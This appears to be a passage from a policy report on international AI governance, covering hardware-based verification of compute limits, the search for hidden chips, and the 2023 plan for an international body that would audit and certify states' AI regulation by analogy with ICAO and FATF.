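Cankaya's system overview differs from the 2025 report on where to examine the data. It would keep all secret data inside the Prover's data center, even during the check. Three small computer clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, would repeat the computation and release a result only if their results matched. This avoids sending secrets abroad but creates many more rooms to guard, and Cankaya warns that even a tiny leak to the Verifier could matter. Cankaya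 also urges researchers to stop trying to build complex chips that two rivals can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

None of these designs helps much if a state has hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including those by Harack, Baker, Scher and their co-authors, and finds that they focus mostly on monitoring known facilities. It argues that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail.

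The research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the illustration, a site of that size could complete the 10^24 FLOP run in about three days.

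Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing, so states would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible today because so few companies can make the chips. Tracking new chips would not account for chips already sold.

All these researchers expect verification to rely heavily on hardware, and none thinks a complete system is ready to install. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because Scher also co-wrote the 2025 report, Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the RAND paper, and Baker and Scher commented on Cankaya's draft.

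### What exists so far

By mid-2026 researchers had many of the parts but no complete system that rival states had tested. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and researchers at Rice University had built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. No one had yet built a version with fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with. The engineering company Amodo Design was studying taps for AI data centers and had run early experiments on proving that a computer's memory had been wiped. The software that reproduces rounding differences worked on a small language model but was not yet efficient.

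Nobody had established how to install and power the taps securely, or how to raise an alarm that the other side could not suppress. Cankaya wants the equipment to be deployable within weeks or months, but no trial has yet confirmed that this is possible.

States would also need a way to handle false alarms. A mismatch could mean cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the Prover can blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks will not deter cheating, but if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn how often it produces false alarms, and agreeing in advance on how far the Prover must open its records after a mismatch.

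## Auditing and certifying states

Under the 2023 plan, governments would regulate their own companies and an international body, the IAIO, would check the governments, so foreign inspectors would not have to examine a leading company's models. The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because companies were doing most of the leading research and because arms control is slow and often fails. They also hoped civilian rules would let governments test methods they might later use on military AI.

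### From a standard to a trade ban

The IAIO would work with national regulators to set minimum standards for AI companies, data centers and states' own systems of regulation. It would audit each state to see whether its laws met the standards and whether its regulators could enforce them, and it would certify states that passed. Trager and colleagues call this jurisdictional certification because it applies to a state's system of regulation rather than to a company or a model.

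The certificate would be valuable because some trade would depend on it. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues call this conditional market access. They argue that international trade law permits it because the rules have exceptions for safety and national security, as long as governments do not use those exceptions as a cover for protectionism.

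The import rule would be the harder one to apply. A customs officer can inspect a crate of chips but can't tell from a finished car which AI system helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Companies could record the AI they used at each step, as timber firms document where their wood came from, but importers would have to trust those records.

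A trade ban also costs the states that impose it, so each would prefer to let the others impose it. This free-rider problem often weakens the enforcement of international agreements. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the ban a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified state would lose its own certificate.

To use invented numbers, suppose a certified state's AI trade is worth 10 with the other certified states and 2 with a state that has just lost its certificate. If banning trade with that state is optional, the certified state can trade with everyone and get 12. If the ban is a condition of certification, the certified state must choose between 10 and 2, so it imposes the ban. Enforcement becomes the default, and a state that wants to avoid it has to persuade the others to change the rules.

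The calculation changes if the uncertified state is a very large market. If trade with it is worth 8 and trade with all the certified states is worth 4, a certified state does better by giving up its certificate. Its departure shrinks the certified market, which gives the next state more reason to leave. Trager and colleagues warn that losing a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against the United States and China, whose AI matters most.

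The founders could reduce this danger by including the biggest markets from the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin with a very partial consensus on standards and draw others in through trade. If the United States and China were both founders, few states could realistically stay out. But the two would first have to agree on the standards and on who decides when a state has failed an audit.

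Trager and colleagues consider reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would encourage those states to join, but it would give them influence over decisions about their own certificates. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than in aviation or nuclear power, so Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN.

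### How aviation, shipping and finance do it

The plan borrows from three existing bodies that audit states and leave the regulation of companies to national authorities. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets standards for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering.

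| Body | What it audits | What can happen to a state that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | How a state oversees civil aviation | Other states restrict its airlines |
| IMO | Whether a state meets shipping standards | Other states detain its ships or refuse them entry to port |
| FATF | A state's laws against money laundering and how well they work | FATF puts it on a public "black" or "grey" list |

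ICAO looks at eight elements of a state's oversight, including its aviation laws, the training of its inspectors, and how it licenses airlines and resolves safety problems. It expresses the result as a percentage, called the *Effective implementation (EI)* score, based on a sample of its standards. ICAO publishes the scores country by country in *Safety Audit Results*. By January 2025 it had carried out audit activities in 187 member states. But states can delay the process, and ICAO postponed ten activities at their request between 2022 and 2024.

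States that do badly in an ICAO audit can get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to offer similar assistance, so that poorer states do not lose access to AI markets just because they cannot afford a good regulator.

ICAO's members can stop an airline from flying, though ICAO itself cannot. China, for example, accepts foreign flight crews' licenses only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. In the United States, when a foreign airline applies for a permit, the Department of Transportation asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether the airline's home regulator can oversee it, and FAA officials normally visit the country to find out. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates the country,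 not individual airlines, on ICAO's eight elements.

A country whose laws or regulator fall short goes into Category 2. Trager and colleagues note that the FAA can then prohibit the country's airlines from operating in the United States, but the penalty is sometimes milder. When the FAA put Costa Rica in Category 2, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones. By April 2025, Costa Rica was back in Category 1 and Bangladesh was in Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

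FATF's members send experts to evaluate one another. The experts compare a state's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and judge whether the state achieves 11 practical outcomes. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to assess outcomes as well, since a state can pass a good law and never enforce it.

### Does auditing states change what they do?

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Flying became much safer, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved enormously over those 75 years, and 1944 was a year of world war. ICAO began mandatory safety audits only in January 1999, so audits cannot explain earlier progress. Its common standards may have helped throughout, but a comparison of two years cannot show how much. It would be more informative to compare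 countries that the FAA downgraded with similar countries that it did not.

The FATF figures are more relevant to the IAIO because they concern how states acted under the kind of pressure the plan would apply. The share of countries complying with the 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. FATF's lists gave governments a reason to change their laws, but the figures do not show what governments would have done without the lists. Compliance also does not mean that criminals launder less money. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trends in money laundering, and therefore FATF's effectiveness, are hard to assess.

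They also cite a 2022 review of treaty research, led by Steven Hoffman, as evidence that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance are the most likely to work. The review's finding, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, was slightly different, because it was treaties about trade and finance that were the only kind to consistently achieve their aims. A safety agreement with trade penalties is not a trade treaty, since states often sign trade treaties to get something they already want, whereas the IAIO would ask them to accept limits on a valuable technology.

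The review does give the plan some support. Across treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that looked likely to help. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, which favors starting the IAIO with a small group. But oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with better results, so audits without penalties might achieve little. Maritime treaties as a group had no measurable effect, although Poirier and Hoffman caution that many treaties have not been studied rigorously enough.

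Even the finding about enforcement may not show cause and effect. Governments may agree to strong penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. In that case, adding the same penalties to an agreement that a government dislikes would change its behavior less than the finding suggests, or would keep it from signing.

### Three licenses

Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standards open, but they sketch one version in which every certified state would require three kinds of license:

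- **Models** trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP. Before training began, the developer would tell its national regulator about the data, hardware and training methods. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would set conditions on access to the finished model.
- **Companies** that train models with more than a certain amount of compute, for which the plan gives no figure. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules in the past.
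- **Data centers** with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Their operators would account for the chips they bought, protect models from theft, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

The licenses reinforce one another because a developer that did not apply for a model license would still need a data center willing to risk its own license.

Trager and colleagues offered the two numbers as examples and expected regulators to adjust the FLOP threshold. The threshold was low even at the time. Epoch AI has estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the threshold. Developers rarely publish such figures for newer models, but at the speed assumed in the earlier illustration, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. In 90 days they would perform about 3 × 10^26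 FLOP, roughly 300 times the threshold.

The model license would therefore almost certainly cover every leading model of 2026, along with many far from the frontier. The data center threshold is also low. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, enough to fill about 20,000 data centers of 1,000 chips each.

Raising the thresholds would spare regulators a lot of work, but as algorithms improve, a higher threshold might let through models that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier. Any limit on training also does not account for what a developer gains by running a finished model for longer or in thousands of copies. For data centers, Trager and colleagues suggest that total processing speed may be a better measure than the number of chips. They also want regulators to consider how well nearby sites are connected, since an operator could otherwise split one large data center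 into several small ones.

### Why national regulators inspect the leading firms

To judge whether a frontier model is safe, inspectors may have to learn how the developer built it, including its algorithms and data preparation. Trager and colleagues think an international body that examined the most advanced companies would probably spread this knowledge to other states. Under their plan, American regulators would inspect American companies and Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese ones. The IAIO would see evidence about how these regulators work and would not need the companies' technical secrets.

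Setting standards could still reveal some secrets. To choose a sensible FLOP threshold, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best algorithms had become, and a state whose company had just found a tenfold efficiency gain would not want to reveal it. Regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's training compute and test scores without learning the algorithm. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without naming their sources. Trager and colleagues expect such procedures to help but not to solve the problem completely.

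The bigger weakness is that a state might shield its own companies. A certificate shows that a regulator has the necessary powers and staff, but not that it used them against the country's most important AI developer. A government that wanted its developer to win the AI race could ignore an unlicensed training run and still pass its next audit, because the run would not appear in the files it gave the auditors.

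Aviation regulators have less reason to cheat in this way. Crashes are hard to hide, and a government gains little from unsafe airlines. A government that lets an AI company cut corners may gain an advantage over its rivals, and outsiders may not find out until the model causes harm.

Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO could inspect companies itself if their home state asked. This would suit smaller states that cannot afford an expert regulator, and it would give their trading partners better evidence of compliance. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspection to elevator inspection. If a sign said that the building's owner had inspected the elevator, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility." But a state shielding a company would not ask for an inspection. Other states could insist on IAIO inspections as a condition of trade, which Trager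 and colleagues expect to be controversial. This condition might also make the ordinary certificate less attractive, because holding one would no longer be enough for trade.

States could also run their own audits of other states, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. A state with advanced AI might know what to look for but not want to explain it to the IAIO. But China would probably be at least as suspicious of American auditors as of international ones, and the Americans would still depend on what the Chinese regulator chose to show them.

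### Where the verification tools fit

In the 2023 plan, technical checks mainly help governments supervise their own companies. Regulators would be able to confirm that a licensed project ran on the hardware its developer had declared. For this capability, Trager and colleagues cite Yonadav Shavit's work on monitoring training. They make international chip tracking optional, although they think it would make the IAIO much better able to judge whether states were complying. Without chip tracking, an auditor who found every license in order could not tell whether the state had an undeclared data center.

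The 2025 report distinguishes direct verification, in which the Verifier examines the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which the Verifier works through another body, such as a national regulator. The IAIO's audits would be indirect. Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, and Provers to prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets. They do not favor either approach, though they describe their technical proposals as if a Verifier would use them directly.

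The two approaches could probably work together, although neither report describes how, so this account is an inference. National regulators would still inspect companies, but hardware in each data center would also make cryptographic commitments to the records of training runs. The IAIO could then choose a few licensed runs at random and have a neutral data center repeat the regulator's tests. This would let the IAIO check the regulator's verdicts without seeing the models. A chip register would help it look for unlicensed runs.

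This would make it much harder for a state to shield a company. It would also require leading states to accept internationally trusted equipment in their data centers, the sort of intrusion the 2023 plan was designed to avoid.

### What governments have done since 2023

Trager and colleagues thought the leading states would probably adopt licensing, or something close to it, along with liability rules. They also urged governments to begin setting up the international system at a global summit and to agree on its structure within six months. As a precedent, they cited ICAO's founding treaty, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944. But the Soviet Union stayed away from those negotiations and did not join ICAO until 1970, so the treaty is a better precedent for agreement among friendly states than among rivals.

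Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit in November 2023. By the time governments met again in Seoul six months later, they had not agreed on anything like the IAIO. Companies at the Seoul meeting promised to identify risks they would not take without safeguards. Trager told the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation that the promises were useful but that regulation should not remain voluntary. He also said standards were slow to appear because standards bodies usually write down what an industry already knows, and researchers are still working out how to make advanced AI safe.

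National rules have not developed as the plan assumed either. The European Union's AI Act allows large fines, but when Trager spoke in June 2024, the EU had not settled many of its requirements for general-purpose models. In the United States, the White House and leading companies reached an accord in the fall of 2026 that includes independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. It does not require companies to adopt either, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The IAIO would have little to certify in a country whose safety rules are voluntary.

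Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two leading AI powers as drifting apart. By September, however, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, as the Atlantic Council noted in *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Three weeks later, the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human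 oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. If adopted, its independent checks could become a step toward the IAIO's audits.

Others still argue for parts of the 2023 plan. United Nations University has called for certification that different jurisdictions recognize and for requiring transparency for market access. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on experience as chair of FATF's risk group to propose a narrower pact. States would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, that would oblige them to slow down or pause. Like Trager, Wagman does not expect perfect verification and wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that states choose to comply.

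Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments might then be willing to create an IAIO within months, but they would still need standards to audit against and regulators able to enforce them.
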